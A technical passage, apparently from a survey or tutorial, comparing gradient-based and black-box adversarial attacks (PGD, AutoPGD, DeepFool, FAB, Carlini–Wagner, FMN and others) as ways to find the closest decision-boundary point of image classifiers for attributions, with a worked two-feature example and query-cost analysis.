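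The simplest way to choose the radii is to fix them in advance. Wang and colleagues, who used PGD to find boundary points for attributions, ran it at l2 radii of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on a standard CIFAR-10 network. The average distance from the input to the points found was 0.412. When they added the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the distance directly, the average fell to 0.120. The fixed radii probably explain part of this gap. The smallest radius was already larger than the final average, and the search compared the misclassified points without first moving them back to the boundary.

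The highest radius in a ladder can also be too small to reach the boundary. For a standard ImageNet network, the highest radius was 1.1, and the search found no misclassified point for 28% of the images. It instead returned the last point of a PGD run, which the network still assigned to the original class. An explanation based on that point would not describe the boundary, so the search should report a failure.

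Bisection over the radius avoids guessing the right range. Cinà and colleagues double the radius after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one of each, then repeatedly test the midpoint, using ten runs in total. But a failed attack does not show that a radius is safe. If the attack misses a point at radius 2, for example, bisection discards every smaller radius as well. A ladder tests each radius separately, so it can still succeed at a smaller radius after a miss at a larger one.

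Cinà and colleagues note that many attack implementations return only the last point of a run, even if an earlier one was better. Their benchmark records every point the attack tests and keeps the closest misclassified one.

### Moving back to the boundary

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* that a misclassified point usually lies somewhat beyond the boundary. A second bisection corrects this by searching the straight segment between the input and the misclassified point. It tests the midpoint and keeps the half with exactly one end in the original class. Each test needs only a forward pass, and twenty tests shrink the segment by a factor of about a million.

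The remaining part of the segment always contains a boundary point, but the bisection searches only one line. If that line crosses the boundary several times, the bisection may not find the first crossing. Even the first crossing is only the closest boundary point in that direction.

If a flat piece of the boundary lies at distance d, a line at an angle θ to the perpendicular meets it at distance d/cos θ. A deviation of 10° adds 1.5% to the distance, and 30° adds 15%. A moderately wrong direction therefore adds little distance if the line still meets the right piece. The serious errors come from lines that meet a different piece.

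### A run on the example

The example has two classes, so the difference of logits is −f. Its gradient is (1, 0) where x2 is below 1, and (1, 4) where x2 is above 1. The boundary point closest to (0, 0) is (0.41, 1.65), at distance 1.70.

With l2, a radius of 2 and a step size of 0.5, PGD moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 0). The next step leads to (2.5, 0), and the projection returns it to (2, 0). There f = 1, so the prediction is still A and the attack has failed, although the ball contains a boundary point. More steps do not help, because the gradient at (2, 0) points straight out of the ball. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) gives two conditions under which a continuous version of PGD stops, this one and a gradient of zero.

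At radius 3.5, PGD reaches (3.5, 0), which belongs to class B. Bisection along the segment then finds the boundary point (3, 0), which is 1.77 times as far from the input as the closest boundary point.

Bisection over the radius gives the same answer with more apparent precision. The attack fails at radii 1 and 2 and succeeds at 4. It fails at 3, where the two logits tie, but succeeds at 3.5, 3.25 and every later midpoint. After ten runs, the search places the distance between 3 and 3.016. This interval only shows where PGD begins to succeed from this starting point, and the true distance is far outside it.

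The l-infinity version fails in the same way, since the sign of a zero component is also zero. If the gradient at (0, 0) were (1, 0.001), the l2 step would still move almost entirely along x1, but the l-infinity step would change both features equally and reach (2, 2) at radius 2. Bisection would then give about (1.4, 1.4), the closest boundary point under that norm.

### Step size and number of steps

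The step size and the number of steps limit how far the attack can travel. In the example, 100 steps of 0.02 cover a distance of 2, so a run from (0, 0) at radius 3.5 would end at (2, 0), short of (3, 0). This mistake is easy to recognise because the loss is still rising at the last step and the point has not reached the surface of the ball.

For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues set the step size to the diameter of the ball, 2r, divided by the number of steps, so a run can cross the ball from any starting point. For CIFAR-10, they used 100 steps of 0.005 at every radius, so a run can move at most 0.5. Runs that start at the input would therefore be identical at radii 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, because they would never move far enough to be projected back into the ball. The larger radii could help only runs that start at random points.

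If the step size is too large, the point jumps back and forth across the ball and the loss goes up and down without settling. Croce and Hein tested seven fixed step sizes, from r/100 to 2r, for 1,000 steps each. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at very small step sizes, which did not give better final results. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a search was.

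A loss that has levelled off is also no evidence that the attack has found the best direction. In the example, the loss levels off after four steps, at (2, 0). Once that happens, trying a new starting point is more useful than taking more steps.

Continuing the attack after the first misclassification can still lead to a closer boundary point. Suppose the attack on the example starts at (1.6, 1.1), with radius 2 and step size 0.5. It first reaches class B after two steps, at (1.31, 1.51), and bisection from there gives a boundary point at distance 1.90. If the attack continues, it slides along the surface of the ball towards (0.49, 1.94), and bisection from that point gives the closest boundary point, at distance 1.70. All of these misclassified points are at distance 2 from the input, so the best one cannot be chosen by distance alone. Bisecting from several of them and comparing the results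 requires only forward passes.

### Starting points and restarts

PGD can start at the input or at a random point within the radius. A run from the input is repeatable, but its first step depends entirely on the local gradient, which may be close to zero for an important feature.

With a uniformly random start in the radius-2 disc, the result in the example depends on whether x2 starts above 1. If x2 starts at or below 1, each step increases only x1 and the projection pulls x2 towards 0, so the attack never crosses the line x2 = 1. If x2 starts above 1, the attack ends near (0.49, 1.94), where f = −1.25, and bisection leads to (0.41, 1.65). The part of the disc above x2 = 1 has an area of 4·arccos(1/2) − √3 ≈ 2.46, out of 4π ≈ 12.57. A random start therefore succeeds with probability 0.196, and ten random starts all fail with probability 0.804^10 ≈ 0.11.

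These odds get much worse with more features. If the classifier had eight more features that did not affect its output, a random start in the ten-dimensional ball would have x2 above 1 with probability 0.041, and ten starts would all miss that region with probability 0.66. With 100 features, a single start would have a chance below one in ten million, because a random point in a high-dimensional ball has only a small component in any given direction. Real networks have many boundary pieces near an input, so a start can find some close point without landing in one particular region, but a few restarts still cover very little of the ball.

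Restarts do help in practice. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist PGD on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with an l-infinity radius of 0.3. The table gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly:

| Steps per run | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty runs of 40 steps found more misclassifications than one run of 100 steps, but took eight times as many steps in total. The shortest search missed at least 3.9% of the images that the longest search found to be vulnerable.

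In another experiment, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers, which they took as evidence that PGD comes close to the best that any gradient-based attack can do. But the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. This spread hardly matters for measuring whether a network resists attack, but it matters a lot for an explanation, because two runs that look equally successful may lead to different pieces of the boundary.

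Some searches restart only after a failure. Mickisch and colleagues, who used DeepFool instead of PGD, added random noise to the image and tried again until the attack succeeded. Restarting this way helps when an attack finds no boundary point, but not when it finds one that is too far away. In the example at radius 3.5, the first run succeeds and leads to (3, 0), so the search would stop there.

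When queries are limited, restarts also leave fewer for trying different radii. One library's version of a PGD variant for the l1 norm made five random starts by default, while the original made one. Cinà and colleagues gave both the same number of queries on CIFAR-10, and the library's version scored 26%, compared with 91% for the original. The library's version had used up its queries before it could try smaller radii.

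### Targeted runs

A targeted run moves the input towards one chosen rival class t, usually by maximising f_t − f_c. The search repeats this for several rivals and keeps the result closest to the original input. The target only guides the search, and Scionis and colleagues note that misclassification into any other class along the way is equally valid.

Targeted runs address the problem with the difference of logits described above, where the boundary with the highest-scoring rival was 2 away and the boundary with C, a lower-scoring one, was only 0.5 away. A run aimed at C would have found the closer boundary. Targeted runs also vary the search direction more systematically than random restarts do, since each run follows a different gradient from the first step.

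Croce and Hein compared nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring other classes, with five untargeted runs from random starts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs found more misclassified images for 35 of 36 networks. For one network, accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually better. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, which had nearly twice as many runs. The example has only two classes, so there is only one possible target and targeted runs add nothing.

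### Masked gradients

Gradients are masked when they give an attack little or no useful information even though misclassified points are nearby. Saturated cross-entropy is one cause, and a better loss removes it. Other causes lie in the network itself, and no loss is certain to fix them. The off unit in the example is a small case of this, since it hides the effect of x2 from any attack that starts at (0, 0).

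An attack that does not use gradients can reveal when gradients are misleading. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes and keeps those that bring the scores closer to a misclassification. Croce and Hein applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with a defence that makes gradients unreliable. The network classified 79.3% of unchanged images correctly. Targeted PGD with an adaptive step size reduced this to 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. If random search finds misclassified points that PGD missed at the same radius, the gradients are probably misleading, and any distance based on them is suspect. If random search finds no such points, the gradients may still be misleading, because random search can also miss misclassified points.

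### AutoPGD

AutoPGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, is the standard refinement of PGD. It adjusts the step size automatically, so the user only sets the radius r, the loss and the number of steps. The step size starts at 2r, which allows the search to explore the whole ball, and is reduced when progress slows.

The algorithm reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

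- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, AutoPGD continues from the point with the highest loss found so far. It also adds momentum by making each move a combination of 75% of the new projected step and 25% of the previous move. This keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly.

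Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD (three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum) on the 43 networks trained against l-infinity attacks. AutoPGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 35 with the DLR loss. The average gain was modest, with AutoPGD reducing accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR, compared with 54.8% and 50.5% for the best fixed setting. Its main advantage is that the step size doesn't have to be tuned for each network.

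AutoPGD's adaptive steps do not solve the problem in the example. From (0, 0) at radius 2, the first step has length 4, and the projection brings the result back to (2, 0). No later step improves on this, so AutoPGD repeatedly halves its step size and keeps returning to the same point. Like ordinary PGD, it needs a different starting point.

AutoPGD is still a fixed-budget attack, and how well it finds close points depends on the search around it. Wang and colleagues ran it only at the largest radius of each ladder, after PGD and Carlini–Wagner, and it did not reduce the average distance for any of their six networks. Cinà and colleagues used it inside their search over radii, with ten runs per image, and it scored 92.9% for l2 on CIFAR-10, level with the best minimum-norm attack they tested.

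## Search methods that minimise the distance directly

Minimum-norm attacks minimise the distance in a single search instead of running PGD at a series of radii. The search returns the closest misclassified point it has found. Some attacks project onto a linear approximation of the boundary, some add the distance to the objective, and some are versions of PGD that change the radius at every step.

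Here x is the input, u is the current point of the search and d = u − x is the change made so far. The margin m(u) is the negated difference of logits, so it is positive until the search reaches the boundary. In the running example, the margin is f(x1, x2) = 3 − x1 − 4·max(0, x2 − 1).

### DeepFool and SuperDeepFool

DeepFool applies the exact formula for linear classifiers over and over. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at u and moves to the nearest point where that approximation is zero:

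u ← u − f(u)·∇f(u) / ‖∇f(u)‖².

DeepFool stops when the predicted class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lengthen the total perturbation by 2%, because the steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it.

With several classes, DeepFool applies the linear formula to each rival class and steps towards the one whose approximate boundary is nearest. In the earlier case where PGD with the difference of logits moved towards rival B and missed the closer boundary with C, DeepFool would choose C. It also needs no radius or step size. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change its steps, so a very confident network does not stall it the way it can stall PGD with cross-entropy.

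On the running example, though, DeepFool makes the same mistake as PGD. At (0, 0), f is 3 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so a single step leads to (3, 0), on the vertical piece of the boundary. Extending the step by 2% gives (3.06, 0). The closest boundary point, (0.41, 1.65), is on the slanted piece.

DeepFool can also reach the right piece but miss the closest point on it. If it starts at (2, 1.1) instead, f = 0.6 and the gradient is (−1, −4), so the step leads to (2.04, 1.24). This point is on the slanted piece, but it is 2.38 from the input, 40% farther than the closest point. The step took the shortest route to the boundary from (2, 1.1) because the formula doesn't take the input, (0, 0), into account. The same thing happens in a deep network whenever DeepFool takes more than one step, since every later step starts away from the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the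 method is greedy and may not find the smallest change.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured both parts of this error on a CIFAR-10 network. Many of DeepFool's changes still altered the prediction after being shortened by almost 10%, so they had gone past the boundary. The team then moved the points back to the boundary and found that many of the changes were not perpendicular to it, although the smallest change must be.

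Their attack, SuperDeepFool, adds a correction for the direction:

u ← x + (d·∇f(u)) ∇f(u) / ‖∇f(u)‖².

The correction moves u to the point closest to the input on the hyperplane that passes through u and is perpendicular to the gradient at u. From (2.04, 1.24) it gives (7/17)·(1, 4) = (0.41, 1.65), which is exactly the closest boundary point. On a curved boundary, the corrected point may fall short of the boundary, so DeepFool steps and corrections alternate until the corrected point is misclassified too.

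The best version runs DeepFool until the perturbed input crosses the boundary, then corrects once, and repeats both steps if necessary. On a CIFAR-10 network, it reduced the median l2 distance from 0.15 to 0.10, while the number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 32. Making three corrections after each DeepFool step gave a median of 0.14. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suggest that repeated corrections undo the progress towards the boundary, and show that corrections alone can shrink the perturbation to zero.

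The correction does not help a search that starts at (0, 0). The change to (3, 0) is already perpendicular to the vertical piece, so the formula returns (3, 0) again.

### FAB: a pull towards the input

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), by Croce and Hein, also uses a linear approximation at u, but it projects two points onto the resulting hyperplane. Let p be the projection of the current point u, and q the projection of the original input x. The next point is a weighted average:

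u ← (1 − α)·p + α·q, with α = min(‖p − u‖ / (‖p − u‖ + ‖q − x‖), α_max).

With α fixed at 0, this would be close to DeepFool, and with α fixed at 1, it would resemble SuperDeepFool's correction. Croce and Hein keep α small when u is near the boundary, because the approximation is reliable only around u and the input may be far away. The upper limit α_max is typically 0.1. The attack also goes slightly past both projections, for example by 5%, to make crossing the boundary more likely.

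Once FAB finds a misclassified point, it moves 10% of the way back to the input and continues from there. This step lets FAB keep looking for smaller changes, whereas DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it finds. After the last iteration, FAB runs three more tests on the segment between the input and the closest misclassified point it found, to bring the result closer to the boundary.

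In the example, the first step starts from (2, 1.1) with α = 0.08. Without the extra 5%, it leads to (1.91, 1.27), at distance 2.29. Ten more rounds of stepping back and projecting reduce the distance to 1.71. FAB is slower here than SuperDeepFool, whose single correction is exact because this piece of the boundary is flat.

Croce and Hein tested the two additions separately on an MNIST network trained to resist l-infinity attacks. The weighted average alone found closer points than DeepFool. With the step back included, α_max = 0.1 did better than α_max = 0, so both additions contributed.

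FAB also handles limits on feature values more carefully. DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards, which can move the point back across the boundary. If x2 could not exceed 1.5 in the example, clipping (0.41, 1.65) would give (0.41, 1.5), which belongs to class A. FAB instead looks for the closest valid point on the hyperplane, which is (1, 1.5).

DeepFool and FAB need a gradient for every class at each step to find the class with the nearest boundary. This takes little compute for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but a lot for the thousand of ImageNet. A targeted version of FAB avoids this by considering only one other class per run.

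### Carlini–Wagner: a penalty with a searched constant

The Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), replaces the condition that the class must change with a penalty. For l2, it minimises

‖d‖² + λ·max(m(x + d), 0).

The first term keeps the change small, and the second is positive only while the network still predicts the original class. An ordinary optimiser can minimise the sum without projecting onto a ball. To keep features between 0 and 1, the attack writes each one as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimises w, which can take any value. The paper also gives versions for the l-infinity distance and for l0, which counts the changed features.

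λ is hard to choose. Along the x1 axis in the example, the objective is x1² + λ·max(3 − x1, 0). For λ below 6, its minimum is at x1 = λ/2, short of the boundary, so with λ = 2 the search stops at (1, 0) and fails. From λ = 6 upwards, the minimum is at (3, 0). In a real network, if λ is too large, the first steps move in the direction in which the margin falls fastest and largely ignore the distance.

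The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest λ that produces a misclassification. In the paper's experiments, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best λ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. These percentages compare distances found with different values of λ, so they do not measure the gap to the true closest point.

No single constant works for all inputs. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images. The original evaluation tried 20 values per image, with 10,000 steps each. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that fixing the constant makes the attack faster. However, a fixed value will often be a poor one because the best value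 varies so widely.

The example also shows that the search can fail even when the objective is correct. For any λ above about 1.05, the overall minimum of the penalised objective is the true closest point, (0.41, 1.65). Gradient descent from (0, 0) never reaches it because the objective has no slope in the x2 direction there. After repeated failures, the binary search raises λ to 6 and returns (3, 0).

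### ALMA and primal-dual attacks: a constant that adjusts itself

Constrained optimisation offers a way to avoid the outer search for λ, which is to update it during the run. An augmented Lagrangian method treats λ as a multiplier and adds a squared penalty with weight ρ. In a standard textbook form, it minimises

‖d‖² + max(0, λ + ρ·m(x + d))² / (2ρ),

then sets λ to max(0, λ + ρ·m(x + d)) and minimises again. The multiplier grows while the original class still leads and falls once the point is beyond the boundary. In the example, with ρ = 1 and λ = 0 at the start, the successive minima reached from the input are (1, 0), (1.67, 0) and (2.11, 0), with λ rising to 2, 3.33 and 4.22. They converge to (3, 0) and λ = 6, the value that Carlini–Wagner has to find by trial.

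*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the textbook method is too slow to compete with other attacks because it completes a full minimisation before each update of the multiplier λ. The paper's attack, ALMA, updates the change and λ together at every step. It smooths λ with a moving average and adapts the step size to the distance in use. ALMA works for l1, l2 and several measures of visual similarity. These similarity measures are useful for counterfactuals when none of the usual norms matches what people notice.

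Primal-dual attacks apply the same principle without the squared penalty. They alternate between a small step in d that lowers ‖d‖² + λ·m(x + d) and a small step in λ that raises it. Scionis and colleagues include primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD) for l2 and primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) for l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity in their collection of attacks.

The proximal version is for norms without a usable gradient. The l1 norm, for example, has a kink wherever a feature is unchanged. A proximal step shrinks every feature's change by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to zero, so features that contribute little to crossing the boundary return to their original values.

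### DDN, FMN and APGD-min: a radius that changes during the run

Another group of attacks keeps the structure of PGD but changes the radius after every step. The radius shrinks if the current point is misclassified and grows otherwise.

Rony and colleagues introduced the Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN) for l2. At each step, DDN moves along the normalised gradient of the cross-entropy loss, multiplies the radius r by 1 − γ or 1 + γ, and rescales the change to length r. It needs no λ, because its objective does not include the distance.

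In the example, with a starting radius of 1 and γ = 0.05, DDN moves outwards along the x1 axis and first crosses the boundary at its 23rd step, at distance 3.07. After that, its steps alternate between falling short of the boundary and crossing it. One decrease followed by one increase multiplies the radius by 1 − γ², or 0.9975, so the radii that cross the boundary slowly shrink. After 18 more steps, the smallest of these is 3.003.

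The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), by Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extends DDN to l0, l1 and l-infinity. It updates the radius by one of three rules, where d* is the smallest successful change so far and 1/p + 1/q = 1:

- If the search has not yet found a misclassified point, r ← ‖d‖_p + m(x + d) / ‖∇m(x + d)‖_q.
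- If it has found one, but the current point is not misclassified, r ← (1 + γ)·r.
- If the current point is misclassified, r ← min((1 − γ)·r, ‖d*‖_p).

It then updates the change:

d ← P_r(d − η·∇m(x + d) / ‖∇m(x + d)‖₂),

where η is the step size and P_r projects the change into the ball of radius r. Finally, it clips the features to their valid ranges.

The first rule uses DeepFool's estimate of the distance, but only to set the radius. In the example, it sets the radius to 3 immediately, whereas DDN needed 23 steps to reach that value. Both γ and η shrink during the run, so the alternation around the boundary diminishes. Unlike DDN, FMN also doesn't rescale every change to the full radius. That rescaling hampers the search for a good direction under other norms, particularly those that favour sparse changes.

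The alternation also brings the change parallel to the gradient, because the radius keeps the point close to the boundary while the gradient steps move it sideways along it. SuperDeepFool reaches the same alignment by an explicit correction.

FMN still has settings, but they seem to matter less than FAB's. Pintor and colleagues compared choosing the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image with using one configuration for all images. On an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, using one configuration raised FAB's median l1 distance from 3.08 to 225.7, but FMN's only from 2.95 to 4.18. Under l2, the increase was less than 20% for both attacks. Croce and Hein state that FAB's settings carry over well between datasets and norms, and Pintor and colleagues ran FAB from another library, so the implementation may partly explain the l1 result.

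FMN did worse where the gradients around the input are flat or noisy. On another MNIST network, its median l2 distance was 0.94, compared with 0.79 for DDN. Changing the attack's components may help in such cases. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) tunes FMN's optimiser, loss and step-size schedule for each network. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version, also starts with an infinite radius so that the first steps are unrestricted. That would not fix the search in the example, because it would still start along x1.

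APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues published in July 2026, applies FMN's idea to AutoPGD. The attack takes its first radius from the linear estimate, then shrinks it towards the best distance after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At AutoPGD's checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and returns to the closest misclassified point so far. Under l1, it keeps the update from AutoPGD's l1 version, which changes only some features at each step.

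### Limits on single features

Attacks that project at every step can enforce extra conditions, such as a limit on how far any one feature may move. A counterfactual for a loan applicant might need such a limit, since some fields can change only a little. The October 2026 work by Shirian and colleagues on capped l1 attacks shows that the limit should be part of the projection. Clipping a finished attack to the cap removes part of the change, and the search can no longer compensate elsewhere. Enforcing the cap during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attacks' success than clipping afterwards.

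The attacks also differ in how much they depend on large single changes. On one CIFAR-100 network, FMN kept 97% of its success when each change was capped at 2/255. SLIDE, another l1 attack, needed a cap of 8/255 to keep at least 95%. These experiments measured success within a fixed l1 budget, so they do not show which attack finds the closest boundary point, but they suggest that the choice of attack can affect which features a counterfactual changes.

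### Why starting points still matter

Every gradient-based attack described here ends at or near (3, 0) under l2 when it starts at (0, 0). Minimum-norm attacks do not require guessing a radius, but they still follow the gradient, so they need other starting points as much as PGD does.

FAB runs first from the input and then from random points whose distance from the input is half the best distance so far. In the example, the first run finds a point at distance 3, so the restarts begin on a circle of radius 1.5. Each restart has a 27% chance of beginning where x2 is above 1, from which it converges to (0.41, 1.65), so the chance that ten restarts all fail is only 4%. With eight irrelevant features added, the chance of success per restart drops to 1.3%, and the chance that all ten fail rises to 88%.

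The search can also start from a misclassified input, such as a training image from a different class. Pintor and colleagues do this with FMN, first running a ten-step bisection towards the original input. From (0, 3) in the example, the bisection ends near (0, 1.75), and FMN then moves along the slanted piece to the closest point. From (4, 0), the search would again end at (3, 0). Such starts may suit high-dimensional inputs better than random noise, because real examples of another class differ from the input in features that matter to the classifier. However, several starts are needed to reach different pieces of the boundary.

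The Brendel–Bethge attack always starts from a misclassified point. It bisects between that point and the input to find the boundary, then moves along the boundary towards the input, using gradients to find the best move within a small trust region at each step. Pintor and colleagues ran it from three random starting points per image and kept the closest result. They ran FMN both from the input and from a misclassified point.

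### Models without gradients

Some models, such as decision trees, have no gradients, and others are available only through an interface that returns a predicted class. Black-box boundary attacks work on both because they need only the predicted class. They start from a misclassified input, bisect the line between it and the original input to reach the boundary, and then test small random moves from there. Simple versions keep any move that brings the point closer to the original input without restoring the original class.

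Other attacks estimate the boundary's normal by averaging the random directions, after reversing those that lead to the original class. They can then treat the boundary as a hyperplane, project the input onto it and bisect again. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that SuperDeepFool resembles these attacks but uses the gradient instead of the estimate.

Estimating the normal takes many queries. For a flat boundary and the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, averaging 3,072 random directions gives a vector about 51° away from the true normal. Using ten times as many directions reduces the error to about 22°. A search can tolerate such errors because it keeps correcting them, but an attribution taken directly from the estimated normal would be very noisy.

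Like Square Attack, these attacks can be used on models whose gradients are misleading. Scionis and colleagues concede that their collection cannot faithfully assess such models because it contains only gradient-based attacks.

### The methods compared

When an attack compares all rival classes, the table counts one gradient per class. All the attacks can converge to a part of the boundary that is not the closest, and the table lists only their other failures.

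| Method | Norms | Gradients per step | Settings to tune | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | l2; adaptable to l1 and l-infinity | One per class | Almost none | Stops at its first crossing, too far away and at an angle |
| SuperDeepFool | l2 | One per class, plus one for each correction | Number of DeepFool steps per correction | Loses progress if corrections are too frequent |
| FAB | l1, l2, l-infinity | One per class | α_max, extrapolation, restarts | Slow with many classes; can be sensitive to settings under l1 |
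| Carlini–Wagner | l0, l2, l-infinity | One | Range of λ, step size, steps per λ | Fails or overshoots if the search for λ is too short |
| ALMA | l1, l2, visual similarity measures | One | Step size, penalty weight, smoothing | Stops before the multiplier has settled |
| Primal-dual | l2 (PDGD); l0, l1, l2, l-infinity (PDPGD) | One | Step sizes for the change and the multiplier | Oscillates around the boundary if the two step sizes are badly matched |
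| DDN | l2 | One | Starting radius, γ, step size | Needs many steps if the starting radius is far off |
| FMN | l0, l1, l2, l-infinity | One | Initial and final values of γ and the step size | Makes little progress where gradients are flat or noisy |
| APGD-min | l1, l2, l-infinity | One | Loss, number of steps | Starts with a poor radius if the gradient at the input is misleading |
| Black-box boundary attacks | Depends on the attack | None | Size and number of random moves | Runs out of queries before it gets close |

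## What the search costs and what a larger budget buys

A search for the closest boundary point can take from three to tens of thousands of passes through the network. The first few hundred passes usually shorten the distance far more than the last few thousand. How a search divides its budget between radii, steps and starting points also matters, sometimes more than the total number of passes.

### Counting queries

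Each forward pass and each backward pass counts as one query. A PGD step needs one of each, so a full PGD search takes

queries per input = 2 × radii × steps × restarts × losses,

where restarts is the number of runs from different starting points. Five radii, 100 steps, three starting points and two losses, for example, come to 6,000 queries. Targeted runs multiply the total by the number of target classes. For attacks that need a gradient for each class, such as DeepFool and FAB, the factor of 2 becomes 11 for ten classes and 1,001 for a thousand. Moving a point back to the boundary by bisection adds only about 20 forward passes.

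Query counts are a fair guide to running time if the code is equally efficient. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues measured 270 seconds for FAB, which made 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes, and 262 seconds for DDN, which made 1,000 of each, so the two kinds of pass seem to take about the same time. The choice of library can matter more. With the same number of queries, PGD took 434 seconds in the Foolbox library and 260 seconds in AdvLib. Unlike Foolbox, AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own radius, which may explain the difference.

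A graphics processor can run the queries for different restarts, targets and radii of a fixed ladder in one batch, because they don't depend on one another. The steps of a single run and the radii of a bisection have to run in order, because each depends on the result of the one before.

By the formula, very different searches can use the same number of queries. In the running example, with the input (0, 0) and an l2 radius of 2, a random start leads to the closest boundary point with probability 0.196. Ten runs of 100 steps use 2,000 queries and all fail with probability 0.11. A hundred runs of ten steps also use 2,000 queries. Ten steps of length 0.5 are enough for every start that can succeed, so the probability that all hundred runs fail is below one in a billion. Image classifiers have far too many features for random starts to work this well, but there too a run gains little from further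 steps once its loss has levelled off.

### A search pipeline, stage by stage

Wang and colleagues use a pipeline of three attacks to find boundary points for their attributions. It runs PGD at a series of l2 radii, then Carlini–Wagner, then AutoPGD with two losses, and keeps the closest misclassified point. Each run takes at most 100 steps. For a standard ImageNet network, PGD uses seven radii from 0.14 to 1.1, which takes up to 1,400 queries. Carlini–Wagner adds up to 200 and AutoPGD up to 400, for a maximum of 2,000.

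The search takes more queries if Carlini–Wagner is run with several values of its penalty constant. With nine values, that stage would take 1,800 queries and the whole search would take 3,600.

Computing the attribution takes far fewer queries than the search. Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from the boundary point to the input, uses 20 points and therefore 40 queries, or 2% of the number used by the search. These 20 points can also form a single batch.

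One experiment in the same work needed another factor in the formula. Wang and colleagues searched for boundary points of a smoothed classifier, which averages the network's behaviour over noisy copies of the input, and computed the gradient for 50 copies at each of up to 40 steps. This required up to 4,000 queries at a single radius, so they limited the experiment to 500 images.

The table shows the average l2 distance after the PGD stage and after Carlini–Wagner. The query totals assume full-length runs and one penalty constant. Robust networks are those trained on adversarial examples, with the perturbation norm and size given in the table.

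| Network | Queries | PGD only | With Carlini–Wagner | Reduction | Images with a misclassified point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1,600 | 0.412 | 0.120 | 71% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, robust (l2, 0.5) | 1,600 | 1.288 | 1.096 | 15% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 2,000 | 0.549 | 0.548 | 0.2% | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, robust (l2, 3.0) | 1,800 | 2.870 | 2.617 | 9% | 74.1% |
| ImageNet, robust (l-infinity, 4/255) | 1,800 | 2.385 | 2.058 | 14% | 98.9% |
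| ImageNet, robust (l-infinity, 8/255) | 1,800 | 2.378 | 1.949 | 18% | 99.1% |

Carlini–Wagner used at most about an eighth of the budget and produced all of the visible improvement after PGD. AutoPGD, which ran only at the largest radius, used between a fifth and a quarter of the budget and did not improve any of the averages.

The success rates did not rise after the PGD stage either. For the standard ImageNet network, all three attacks had a distance limit of 1.0 or 1.1, so the last 600 queries, used by the later stages, could not succeed on any image whose boundary was farther away. Another PGD run, at radius 2.2, would have taken 200 queries and might have reached the boundary for many of these images.

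PGD may not have found the closest points on standard ImageNet, even though Carlini–Wagner improved on them only slightly. From 0.3 upwards, the radii were 0.2 apart. If boundary distances are spread evenly between two radii and PGD continues to the surface of the ball, its points are on average 0.1 too far away, and a good minimum-norm attack should remove some of that excess. Carlini–Wagner may have worked badly with the chosen step size and 100 steps. A bisection from each PGD point would have checked for closer boundary points with little compute.

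### Why Carlini–Wagner helped so much on CIFAR-10

The search probably causes part of the gap on the standard CIFAR-10 network because it uses coarsely spaced radii, starting at 0.2, and does not bisect back to the boundary. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap this explains.

The PGD radii were 0.2 apart. If PGD had succeeded at every radius within which the full pipeline found a misclassified point, and every run had ended on the surface of its ball, each PGD distance would have been at most 0.2 above the pipeline's final distance for the same image. The average PGD distance would then have been at most 0.320, but it was 0.412.

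Coarse radii can therefore explain at most 0.2 of the 0.292 gap. The remaining third must come from runs that failed to find a misclassified point inside their ball, which forced the search to use a larger radius. Bisection might have improved some of these results too, because the line from the input to a point at distance 0.6 can cross the boundary much closer to the input. This is an inference from averages, and only a new run with smaller radii and bisection could confirm it.

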